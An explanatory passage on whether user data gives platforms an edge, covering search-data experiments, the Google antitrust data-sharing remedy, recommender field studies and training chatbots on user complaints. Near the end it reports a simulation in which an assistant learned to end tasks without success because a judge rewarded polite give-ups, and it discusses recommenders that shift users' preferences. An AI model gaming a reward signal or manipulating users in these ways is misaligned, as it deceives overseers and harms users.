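Google's data would raise the same click measure by 1.3 points, about a twelfth of the drop caused by reversing the page. If market share responded in proportion, Bing would gain about 0.3 percentage points among people who had tried it, and less than 1 point even at the top of the range. This calculation is crude, but Allcott and colleagues' full model produces a similar result. When they simulated data sharing on its own, Google's market share fell by 0.002 percentage points, because most Google users would never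 find out that Bing had improved. Even when users had accurate beliefs about both engines, sharing lowered Google's share by less than half a point.

Habit and unfamiliarity mattered much more. A third of the Google users who accepted payment to try Bing chose to keep it. In the model, giving everyone accurate beliefs and removing the obstacles to switching would raise Bing's share from 11% to 26%. Data feedback strengthened the effects of such changes by only about a tenth, so these estimates show a weak data network effect.

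The experiment has limitations. It left out phones, and its participants were better educated than the average American. Two weeks may be too short for frustration with poor results to build up. The experiment also compared Google and Bing, so it doesn't show how people would respond if an engine as weak on rare queries as Cliqz suddenly became good at them.

Klein and colleagues point out that global market shares hardly changed in the year and a half after Bing integrated ChatGPT in February 2023. They take this as a sign that a better algorithm can't overcome Google's advantage in data. But Allcott and colleagues' explanation fits the result equally well, since people who never open Bing won't notice that its algorithm has improved.

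### Google's own test

In August 2024 a US federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising through exclusive distribution agreements. These agreements made Google the default search engine on many devices and browsers. This brought it more searches and therefore more data, so the value of that data became an important issue in the case.

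During the trial, Google's expert witness, Edward Fox, presented an experiment in which Google retrained parts of its ranking system with less user data. A score based on human ratings of the top five positions on the page fell by 0.113, with a margin of error of 0.117, so the real effect may have been zero. Google led Bing by 3.924 on the same measure. Fox concluded that user data accounted for about 3% of that gap.

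Oard (2023), testifying for the government in *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard*, objected that Google had retrained only six components, which it chose for their expected effect on the ordinary web links. Other parts of the system also use interaction data, including spelling correction and the features that show images or maps. A system called Glue combines clicks, hovers, scrolls and swipes to decide whether and where such features appear. Oard noted that Fox had never stated that Google retrained Glue.

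The test also couldn't measure the value of fresh data, because it used a frozen copy of the search engine. A live version of Glue uses the last 24 hours of logs, with a delay of about ten minutes. On the day of an attack in Nice, people who searched for "nice pictures" wanted news from the French city, and the system could learn from their behaviour to stop showing pretty images. Google's engineers also study logs to find weaknesses and decide which changes to release, and the frozen copy kept the improvements they had already made that way.

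Oard argued that the 3.924-point lead itself overstated Google's advantage over Bing. Google trained several components on the same kind of human rating that the test used, while Bing did not. The raters also saw mobile pages, whereas an internal Google document from 2020 described the two engines as comparable on desktop. If the true lead is smaller, user data explains more than 3% of it.

The omitted components and the frozen copy are the more serious problems, because they make 0.113 a measure of only part of what user data does for Google. Even so, the effect is not trivial. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president who works on search, testified that removing Wikipedia from the index would lower search quality by about half a point on Google's rating scale. If the scales are comparable, the measured effect of the data cut was over a fifth of that.

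The public version of Oard's slides omits how much data Google removed, so the result can't be placed on a learning curve. More importantly, even a perfect test would start from Google's enormous supply of data. Oard estimated from 2020 market shares that Google collects more user data in 13 months than Bing does in 13 years. Cliqz lost nothing on its most popular queries when it gave up 90% of its data, but was short of data on rare ones. Google could likewise lose a lot of data without much harm, while a small rival would benefit greatly from receiving it. Oard claimed that Fox's own results showed a substantial effect on rare queries, but the figures are redacted.

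### Who can get Google's data

The court ordered Google to share some of its data with rivals, to take away part of what it had gained from the illegal agreements and to promote competition. It set out the remedies in September 2025 and entered the final judgment that December. According to FindLaw, Google must make a one-time release of certain index data, such as which pages it has crawled and when it last updated them. It must also make a limited number of releases of user-interaction data, including how people click on results, with privacy safeguards. The court refused to include advertising data because the government hadn't shown how sharing it would increase competition in search advertising.

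The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), allows only a "Qualified Competitor" to receive the data. To qualify, a company must meet data-security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to US national security, and show that it plans to invest and compete "in or with" the markets for general search or search text ads. It must prove this again every year. Google (2025) asked the court to stop recipients from selling or passing on the data, arguing that such transfers would defeat the purpose of the remedy and endanger users' privacy.

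AI chatbot companies can qualify. The court added the words "or with" so that a company could be eligible if it competes with search engines but doesn't run one. The court also limited the judgment's definition of generative AI products to those one of whose main functions is answering questions on a wide range of topics. This covers a general chatbot but not an AI feature in a photo app. The judge named OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo as companies that should have no trouble renewing their status each year.

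The remedy gives recipients only a small number of data releases, which can help with rare queries that recur over months but not with a news event that began an hour ago. Privacy safeguards may be a bigger problem. Queries that only a few people have typed are especially valuable to a small engine, but they are also especially likely to identify someone, for instance by including a name and a medical condition. If Google removes these queries before sharing the data, its rivals will mostly receive data about popular queries, and Cliqz already had more of that than it needed.

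The judgment could still change. In July 2026, the government asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly ruling (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

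In the European Union, Google's duty to share search data comes from legislation and does not depend on a finding that it broke competition law. Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act, whose obligations have applied to the largest platforms since March 2024, gives other search engines the right to request ranking, query, click and view data from a dominant one. Unlike the US remedy, it covers paid as well as free results, and it requires personal data to be anonymised. Klein and colleagues see their results as support for this rule, although they describe data sharing as necessary for competition but probably not sufficient. The article does not mention chatbots, so an AI company can claim data under it only if its product counts as an online search engine.

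## How much does user data improve recommendations, and by what measure?

Recommenders depend more heavily than search engines on records of what people did before, because they have no query to work from and must guess what people want. In the field experiments, personal data makes recommendations more effective, sometimes by a very large amount, but it is less clear what "effective" means. The Cliqz researchers could ask people to rate search results, while studies of recommenders mostly count clicks, purchases or time spent, and people can click more without being better served.

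### Longer histories and more products

Demand forecasting avoids this problem, because the forecaster can later check the prediction against actual sales. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, used Amazon's retail sales data to find out which kind of extra data made its forecasts more accurate. They looked at the number of products, N, and the number of periods for which a product had been on sale, T. In theory, the relative forecast error should shrink at the rate

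1/√N + 1/√T,

so quadrupling the length of a product's history would halve the second term. Forecasts did improve as histories got longer, but adding products made essentially no difference. A year of kettle sales helps to predict next month's kettle sales, and sales records for thousands of other products apparently add very little.

This limits one version of the claim that big retailers benefit from their data, since selling more kinds of products doesn't improve a shop's forecasts. A rival that starts selling kettles today is at a disadvantage, but the disadvantage shrinks as the rival builds up its own sales history. Neither N nor T is the number of customers, so the study leaves out the quantity that matters most for a data network effect.

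Products with long histories may also differ from products that Amazon soon stops selling. In an earlier version of their paper, Bajari and colleagues warned that the gain might not be the causal effect of longer histories, as Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021) note in *The Editor and the Algorithm*. Claussen and colleagues used an experiment to avoid this problem.

### A news editor against an algorithm

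The experiment ran from December 2017 to May 2018 on the home page of a large German news site, where an editor arranged about 80 articles in a single column. In randomly chosen sessions, an algorithm picked the fourth article, leaving the editor's top three in place. The algorithm predicted which category of news the reader was most likely to click on, using the reader's past clicks and what other readers were clicking at the time. For a reader with no history, it used only the other readers' clicks.

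For readers with up to three earlier visits, the editor's choice got more clicks. At about five visits, the algorithm's choice was clearly ahead, and at 50 visits it got 18.5% more clicks than the editor's. The gain stayed roughly flat after that, although some readers had made more than a thousand visits. The fourth slot got an average of 0.027 clicks per session, so an 18.5% gain is about one extra click every 200 sessions.

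The average effect is less certain than this pattern. Claussen and colleagues report that the algorithm raised clicks on the slot by about 4%, but this figure compares sessions by the same reader, so it leaves out people who came only once. A plain comparison of all sessions shows a fall of 1.1%. About a fifth of the sample came from single visits, where the algorithm had no personal data. The 1.1% fall matters for a publisher planning to automate the slot for everyone, while the 4% gain is a better guide for a site with loyal readers.

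When more people had visited the site the day before, the algorithm had more data from other readers and did better with new readers whose tastes were close to average, but no better with those whose tastes were unusual. The researchers call this a local data network effect. More users help a search engine with rare queries, but a reader with unusual interests needs data from people with similar tastes, so extra visitors who mostly read the main stories don't help. This part of the evidence is weaker because nobody randomised the number of visitors, and busy news days differ from quiet ones in other ways.

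Someone had mistakenly written the year 2017 into the code, so the algorithm received no new personal data for the first six days of January 2018. Clicks on its choices fell to 11% below the editor's, and its performance got worse each day. Readers with long histories were affected less. Profiles of readers' interest in the news were out of date within days, whereas Reddit text takes years to lose half its value for predicting new posts. The algorithm also did worse when the news was surprising, such as during sudden developments in Germany's coalition talks or when German athletes won Olympic gold medals.

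If 50 visits are enough and last month's clicks are stale, a large archive does little to keep competitors out. Sen said in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research Examines Algorithms vs Editors* that data can give a news organisation some strategic advantage but "doesn't seem to be a runaway hit".

### Alibaba without personal data

The largest effect comes from Alibaba, the Chinese shopping platform. In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), Sun, Yuan and colleagues randomly divided 555,800 customers into two groups on an ordinary day in summer 2019. One group saw the usual home page recommendations. The other saw recommendations from the same algorithm run without any personal data, including age, sex and past clicks and purchases. The algorithm could still use data about sellers and products, including each product's popularity. Popularity data also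 comes from users, so the experiment measures the value of knowing the individual customer, not of user data as a whole.

The share of recommended products that customers clicked on fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, and sales through the recommendations fell by 81%. According to CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun works, the number of different products recommended dropped from 4 million to about 280,000, and the top 1,000 products filled 90% of the slots. Small and medium-sized sellers lost 90% of their sales through this channel, compared with 79% for leading sellers.

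These customers could still use the search bar, and many did. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, tracked the same customers' activity in the search channel. The table gives averages per customer, and the last column sums the two channels.

| Measure | Recommendations, with personal data | Change without it | Search, with personal data | Change without it | Change in both together |
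|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products seen | 116.9 | −39.0 | 120.1 | +8.5 | −13% |
| Clicks | 5.28 | −4.42 | 4.94 | +0.31 | −40% |
| Orders | 0.022 | −0.019 | 0.106 | +0.0075 | −9% |
| Value of sales | 1.36 | −1.11 | 9.11 | +0.58 | −5% |

Most sales came through search, and extra searching made up for about half of the sales lost from recommendations. The combined loss was therefore about 5%, compared with 81% for recommendations alone. Sales vary so much between customers that the 5% figure has a margin of error of roughly 6 points. The 9% fall in orders is more reliable, with a margin of about 2 points. Personal data was clearly worth something to Alibaba, but a team that looked only at its own recommendation slots would overestimate its value to the company many times over.

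A one-day experiment can overstate or understate the long-term loss from removing personal data. Some customers may have bought the same thing a day later, and Alibaba would probably design a better substitute if it had to work without personal data permanently. Both would make the real loss smaller. But months of poor recommendations might have led some customers to stop opening the app, which would make the loss larger.

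Personal data still made a much larger difference at Alibaba than at the German news site. On the news site, it made a difference of 18.5% to a slot that an editor would otherwise have filled from 80 articles. At Alibaba, it replaced a list of popular products with a personal selection from two billion listings. The value of personal data therefore depends on how many options there are and how good the recommender would be without it. The second factor is easy to forget when someone quotes the 81%.

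### Does the improvement continue at large scale?

Some newer recommenders are designed like language models and learn to predict the next event in a person's history. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026) describes one such system, which has a core of one billion parameters and was trained on trillions of units of recorded behaviour. Its developers found that scaling was "useful but uneven". Each recommendation task followed its own curve and seemed to have its own ceiling, so a larger model could still improve a lot on one task but only a little on another. These ceilings play the same role as E_min in the learning curve.

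These curves show what happens as the model grows, so they don't measure the benefit of more data. *GEMs* (2026) tested a new recommender for seven days on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. The control group, 5% of users, got recommendations based on their latest 256 interactions. Another 5% got recommendations from a model built to handle much longer histories. The two groups differed in both the amount of data and the design of the model, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of more data either.

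The Kuaishou researchers ran the live test because better predictions on stored data don't always produce better results with real users. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) uses regularities in scaling curves to estimate efficiently which additional inputs will improve a recommender. The method found many inputs that improved a leading model's results on MovieLens-20M, a public dataset of film ratings. Because those results also come from stored data, the method is a promising way to choose what to test, but a live test is still needed to show whether the inputs help users.

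### More engagement and less welfare

Even a live test can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. A party guest may eat a whole bowl of crisps and still wish the host hadn't refilled it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models online platforms whose users are inconsistent in this way. It assumes that a platform's operators sincerely want to make users happy but can see only what users do, so they treat longer sessions as a sign of happier users.

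In the model, each user has an impulsive side, called system 1, and a reflective side, called system 2. The researchers treat the preferences of system 2 as what the person really wants. The user looks at one item after another, such as videos, and four numbers determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as it still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in that time.
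- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 wants another.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user moves on to the next item without thinking.

System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once it has had enough, the user leaves at the first item that doesn't appeal to system 1, and by then has watched p/(1 − p) unwanted items on average. These have no value to system 2 and still take up time. The average net value of a session is therefore

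(v − W)/(1 − q) − W·p/(1 − p).

Suppose a video platform starts with v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0.5. The average session contains five wanted videos and one unwanted video, and its net value is 5 − 1 = 4. The platform then collects more data and uses it to lengthen sessions. The table shows three possible results.

| | v | q | p | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
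| Before | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| More videos that the user wants | 2 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Better videos that are harder to stop watching | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| The same videos, even harder to stop watching | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | −3 |

In the second and third rows, the average session grows from six videos to nine. An A/B test that measured session length would rate the two changes equally, although the user's welfare rises from 4 to 7 in the second row and halves in the third. The recommendations in the third row did improve, since each wanted video is worth more than before, but the extra unwanted videos reduce welfare by more than that improvement adds.

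In the last row, a visit would last 14 videos on average and leave the user worse off than staying away. System 2 can foresee this, so the user stops visiting. With these numbers, the break-even point is p = 6/7, or about 0.86. Sessions get longer as the platform raises p towards that point, and the user quits once p passes it. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this could explain why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among a platform's heaviest users.

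More data doesn't have to lead to the third row, because whether engagement and welfare rise together depends on what content is available and which of its features the platform ends up selecting for. The model doesn't estimate p for any real service, so we can't tell from it how common the bad cases are. Its starting point is also open to objection. People sometimes say they should watch fewer silly videos because it sounds respectable, and their later regret isn't obviously a better guide to their interests than their choice at the time. Even so, Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier, which is hard to explain if time spent is a good measure of value.

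### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter, now called X. The researchers audited the platform in early 2023 without the company's help. For each participant, they collected the posts Twitter's ranking algorithm had selected and the latest posts from accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets in random order, including whether they wanted to see posts like these.

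Compared with the simple feed, the engagement ranking showed more emotionally charged posts and more posts expressing anger or hostility towards the other political side. Participants said the political posts it selected made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer these posts to the political posts in the simple feed. An early version of the study found that they did tend to prefer the algorithm's choices for posts in general, so the gap between what engaged them and what they wanted was clearest in politics.

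The researchers also worked out what would have happened if Twitter had ranked the same posts by the participants' own answers. The posts shown would have contained less anger, partisanship and hostility towards opponents. But participants tended to rate posts from their own side higher, so this ranking might have strengthened echo chambers. Stated preferences have biases too. People who rate a chatbot, for example, may reward it for flattering them.

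This is field evidence about which posts a deployed ranking algorithm selected for its users, but it doesn't show how the feed affected them over several months. The researchers calculated the ranking by stated preference from posts they had already collected, and nobody used it as a live feed, so the study can't show whether people would have visited less or been more satisfied. The researchers also didn't vary how much data Twitter had. The audit shows what Twitter's ranking selected for, and more data would presumably have helped it select for the same things more accurately.

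### Learning from choices the recommender caused

A recommender that retrains on its own logs can also confuse the effect of its past placements with users' taste. Suppose two songs are equally good, but a music service puts one at the top of the page and the other halfway down. The first gets 60 plays and the second gets 20. If the service treats plays as a measure of taste, it will estimate that people like the first song three times as much and keep it at the top. The next set of logs will then seem to confirm that estimate.

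In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated this loop with artificial users and items. They therefore knew how much each user would really value each item, which no company knows about its customers. They repeatedly retrained several kinds of recommender on choices that users had made under earlier recommendations. The users' choices became more alike than their tastes justified, with no gain in utility.

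The simulation shows how the mechanism can work, but the size of the effect depends on its assumptions about how users choose and how strongly they favour items near the top. Real companies can weaken the loop by occasionally showing random items and correcting for an item's position on the page.

The field experiments provide only indirect evidence, and it is mixed. On the German news site, the algorithm reduced the variety of topics each person read, and the effect grew with more visits. This kind of narrowing can make readers less alike, as when one sees more and more football and another more and more finance. At Alibaba, removing personal data concentrated recommendations much more on the same few products, so personalisation was making customers' recommendations less alike. The customers in the simulation would probably also have looked more varied if the comparison had been with a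 list of bestsellers instead of their true tastes.

### Changing what users want

The discussion so far has assumed that users' tastes are fixed, but a recommender might also get more engagement by changing them. Suppose a viewer is shown one video a week and clicks on 60% of cookery videos and 50% of celebrity gossip videos. Each gossip video shown raises the gossip rate by 10 percentage points, up to 90%, while the cookery rate stays the same. A recommender that maximises the next click will always show cookery and average 6 clicks over ten weeks.

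A recommender that maximises clicks over all ten weeks will do better by showing gossip. The click probabilities are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in the first four weeks and 0.9 in each of the other six, for a total of 8. The result is worse in the first week, but a viewer who likes gossip is easier to please later. No engineer has to intend this, as long as the training rewards results over a long enough period and the data contains enough information about how people's tastes respond to recommendations.

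Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that systems trained for long-term engagement have a direct incentive to shift users' preferences. They propose that developers train a model of users on past interaction data and use it to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences before releasing it. It is harder for developers to decide which changes are acceptable, because people's tastes change all the time, and someone who comes to love jazz because of a recommendation has not obviously been harmed.

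One proposed answer is to penalise the recommender for moving users' tastes too far from how they would have changed without its influence. In simulations, recommenders trained with this penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still got engagement. But because all the users were simulated, this doesn't establish that any commercial recommender manipulates people's tastes, or that developers could reliably predict such changes in real life.

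Field evidence supports a much weaker claim, that recommendations can quickly affect what people look for. Without personal data, Alibaba's home page showed customers more than four times as many furniture and grocery products as before. The number of products those customers saw through their own searches in these categories rose by 26%, and by 30% among customers whose main interest had been in other categories. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations create new demand, and the customers' searches in these categories did become more general, as one would expect from people who are just starting to look. The home page may also simply have reminded customers of things they already needed. The experiment lasted a day, and the algorithm wasn't designed to change anyone's interests, so the experiment can't show whether the change would last or whether a recommender would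 learn to cause it.

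## Do conversation logs make language models better?

Chatbot users often reply to a bad answer by explaining what was wrong with it, whereas viewers who skip a video give no explanation. In most published experiments, training on these replies improved small language models. It is harder to show that the replies caused the improvement, because the researchers usually made other changes at the same time, such as adding answers from a stronger model.

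### From a complaint to training data

Companies rarely publish their logs, so public research relies mainly on two collections. WildChat contains over a million conversations with ChatGPT from people who got free access in exchange for sharing their chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of the feedback in conversation logs. A user asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer YES or NO. The model replies, "YES, water is wet." The user writes back, "I said YES or NO only."

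A developer has to find this reply before using it. Typically, a language model reads the whole conversation and labels each user message as a rephrased request, a complaint that explains how to fix the answer, a complaint that doesn't, a request for clarification, or praise. Anything else, such as a new question, counts as no feedback. The reply about YES or NO is a complaint that explains the fix.

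The developer can then give the original answer a low reward. It can also ask a model for a revised answer, in this case just "YES", and train on that as an example to imitate. Or it can combine the two answers into a preference pair, with "YES" as the better one.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. It predicts people's choices from the two answers' scores just as a reward model does, but calculates each score, r, from the language model itself:

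r = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the original model, and β is a constant. Training raises the predicted preference for "YES", which it can do only by increasing the probability of "YES" relative to that of the longer answer.

Users express dissatisfaction more often than praise in conversation logs. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. In about 27% of them, the user tried a request again and included some feedback, while just over 1% expressed praise. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports dissatisfaction in 12% of about 89,000 WildChat conversations and satisfaction in 5%.

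The labels contain many errors. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with the researchers' own for every follow-up message in about a hundred conversations. Only 61% of the messages the model flagged were feedback, and it found 36% of the feedback in the conversations. Newer models probably do better, but people don't always agree on the labels either. The researchers' agreement with one another on whether a message contained feedback was 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

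Praise can also be a poor sign that an answer was good. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Users often praised the model for complying with an inappropriate request, and some used praise to coax it into doing something harmful. Training that simply encouraged praised answers and discouraged criticised ones had mixed results, so most newer methods concentrate on complaints.

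### Does the content of a complaint help?

Liu and colleagues took conversations in which users had complained and asked GPT-4o-mini to answer the original request again. In one version, GPT-4o-mini saw the first answer and the complaint; in the other, it saw only the request. They then trained two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate 20,000 of the new answers. In both versions the trained models learn from a stronger model, so the difference between the versions measures what the complaint adds.

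The table gives the results for WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions written by people, while WildBench uses longer and harder requests from real users. GPT-4 scored the answers to both. The two scales aren't comparable, and WildBench scores can be negative.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
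| Random requests, new answers | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Criticised requests, new answers without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Criticised requests, new answers using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the long ones. With the LMSYS logs, it raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score, made no difference to Mistral's, and again lowered both models' WildBench scores. Training on random requests with new answers gave the best WildBench results. This method still uses interaction data, because real users wrote the requests, but it ignores everything they said about the answers.

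A complaint often adds a requirement, which may explain the harm. Suppose someone asks for a summary of an article and then says it should be in French. Training pairs the French summary with the original request, which didn't mention French, so the model may learn to guess at requirements nobody has stated. Liu and colleagues suggest that this could make a model follow instructions less closely, which would matter more on WildBench because its requests spell out what the user wants.

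Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that user complaints are useful and that AI judges fail to detect their usefulness. They had a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, revise 1,000 answers that real users had criticised. Another model checked whether each revision dealt with the complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of complaints resolved from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

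But when an AI judge chose between the two revisions, it usually preferred the one written without the complaint. Even when only the revision written with the complaint had resolved the issue, the judge chose it just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. The judge seemed to favour better style over corrected content.

This is good evidence that a complaint about an answer helps a model fix it, but it doesn't refute Liu and colleagues' training results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers, which only had to help the person who complained, and trained no models. Training has to help later users, who may want something different.

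The check also favours the informed revision, because the checking model is given the same complaint as the reviser. If a user says that an answer is too long, a reviser given that complaint will shorten the answer, while one without it may correct a factual error instead and fail the check. Human reviewers examined 63 of the checks on real conversations and agreed with them only a little more often than chance (kappa 0.24). This low agreement also weakens the 34% and 54% figures, which rely on the same checks to decide which revision was right.

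Don-Yehiya and colleagues' artificial examples are more convincing. They planted errors in good answers, for instance by deleting part of a database command so that it erased every user instead of only the inactive ones. Because they knew what was wrong, the check was much more reliable (kappa 0.81). The large model's success rate rose from 86% to 96% when it saw a simulated complaint that explained the fix. When only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the error, the judge preferred it just 55% of the time.

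So AI judges overlook some real corrections, which could explain part of Liu and colleagues' result. The same judge scored both of their benchmarks, so a general bias against answers based on feedback should have lowered the MT-Bench scores too. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that judges miss more corrections on problems that a strong model can't fix unaided, and that kind of bias would lower scores more on WildBench, the harder benchmark. Having expert human judges rescore the trained models would help show whether judge bias contributed to the result.

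### Learning from the user's next message

Kleine Buening and colleagues do without the revised answer. Their method uses a model's ability to see its own mistake once the user has pointed it out:

1. Take the conversation so far (x), the answer (y) and the user's next message (o).
2. Calculate the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer, given x and the tokens before it. A token is a word or part of a word.
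3. Add o to the prompt as a message from the future, and have the same model calculate the probabilities for the same answer again.
4. For each token y_i, calculate A_i = log p(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) − log p(y_i | x, earlier tokens).
5. Train the model, without o in the prompt, to make tokens with a positive A_i more likely and tokens with a negative A_i less likely.

In the exchange about water, suppose the model gives the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6, but only 0.03 when the complaint that follows is included in its context. Then A_i is log(0.03/0.6), or about −3, and training makes the comma much less likely. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.70 to 0.75, its A_i is only about 0.07, so training hardly changes it, and the model learns to answer "YES" and stop.

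Distillation trains one model to match the probabilities of another, called the teacher. The researchers call their method self-distillation because the teacher is the same model with more information. The method needs no stronger model and no reward model. User replies unrelated to the model's answer also have little effect on training. When a user asked for an email and then asked a multiplication question, the two sets of probabilities were almost the same, so there was little to learn.

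The researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. The table shows scores before and after training. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses an AI judge and corrects for answer length. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the Arena-Hard column covers maths and coding, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

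| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but got slightly worse at maths and coding. The other improvements are small, but most scores rose or stayed level, which is encouraging for such messy data.

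Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers in the logs halved its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the gains didn't come from copying ChatGPT. Selecting the conversations did help. Qwen3-8B gained 2.6 points on AlpacaEval with the selected conversations but 1.4 with a random sample of WildChat, and the random sample lowered its Arena-Hard score by 0.6.

None of these controls isolates the users' contribution by repeating the same training with criticism written by another model in place of the users' replies. If the model-written criticism worked equally well, a developer wouldn't need the users. Kleine Buening and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a reasonable complaint from an attempt to push the model into unsafe behaviour.

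### How much of the gain comes from users?

Jin and colleagues included a control that comes closer. They had Llama-3.1-8B revise its own answers based on users' complaints, then trained it with DPO to prefer the revisions. To test the trained model, they gave an AI judge a user's earlier chats and asked whether that user would prefer the new model's answer or ChatGPT's original one.

Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 52.0% after training on answers it had rewritten with the complaints in view. Training on answers it had rewritten without seeing the complaints raised its win rate to 46.3%, so the complaints account for only 5.7 points of the 19.5-point gain. They added very little on standard tests. Llama scored 35.2% on AlpacaEval and 51.2 on Arena-Hard when trained with the complaints, compared with 34.7% and 50.0 without them.

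Even this gain depended on filtering. A reward model trained on other data discarded revisions that scored worse than the original answer, and further quality checks removed more examples. Without this filtering, training on complaints raised the win rate by only 2.5 points.

Jin and colleagues did find one advantage for products with many users. Training on conversations from 1,268 people worked better than training on the same amount of data from 10. But this benefit comes from variety, and 1,268 users is a tiny number for a commercial chatbot.

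In DRIFT's preference pairs, the worse answer is the ChatGPT reply that the user criticised. The better one is a new answer that the model in training generates when given the complaint. The method raised Qwen2.5-7B's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.7. It also beat a version in which the model generated both answers, one when given the complaint and one without it.

Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that real dissatisfaction is especially informative. But in DRIFT, unlike the other version, an older ChatGPT wrote the worse answers, so the model may partly be learning to avoid an older model's habits. Pairing the new answers with ChatGPT replies that nobody criticised would separate the two explanations.

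Much of the improvement seems to have come from a few hundred good examples. Before the main training, Wang and colleagues trained the model on 491 pairs in which a user had disliked the first answer and liked the revised one. This alone raised the 7-billion-parameter model's length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 39.7% to 42.1%. Two rounds of training on about 11,000 complaints then raised it to 42.7%.

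### When polite users teach the wrong lesson

These experiments trained models on fixed sets of old logs. In a deployment feedback loop, each version learns from users' reactions to the previous one, so mistakes in interpreting the feedback can build up.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated this with a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, working as a shopping assistant. Every night it trained on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 out of 100 to about 62 within a week and stayed there.

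In other runs, a second small model judged each attempt from the customer's reaction. Some simulated customers gave up politely, thanking the assistant for trying and saying they would look elsewhere. An early version of the judge counted these attempts as successes. In three of the five runs with that version, scores fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night, because the assistant had learned to finish without buying anything.

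Kongsilp then built a stricter judge that accepted an attempt only if the customer's reaction showed clear approval of the result. After two weeks, four of five runs reached 53–60, close to the scores of the runs that used the true outcome. By day 60 those four had dropped to between 9 and 22, although at least 90% of the attempts used for training were real successes. Kongsilp doesn't know why. The judge accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when the true outcome was used, so a shortage of examples may be part of the reason.

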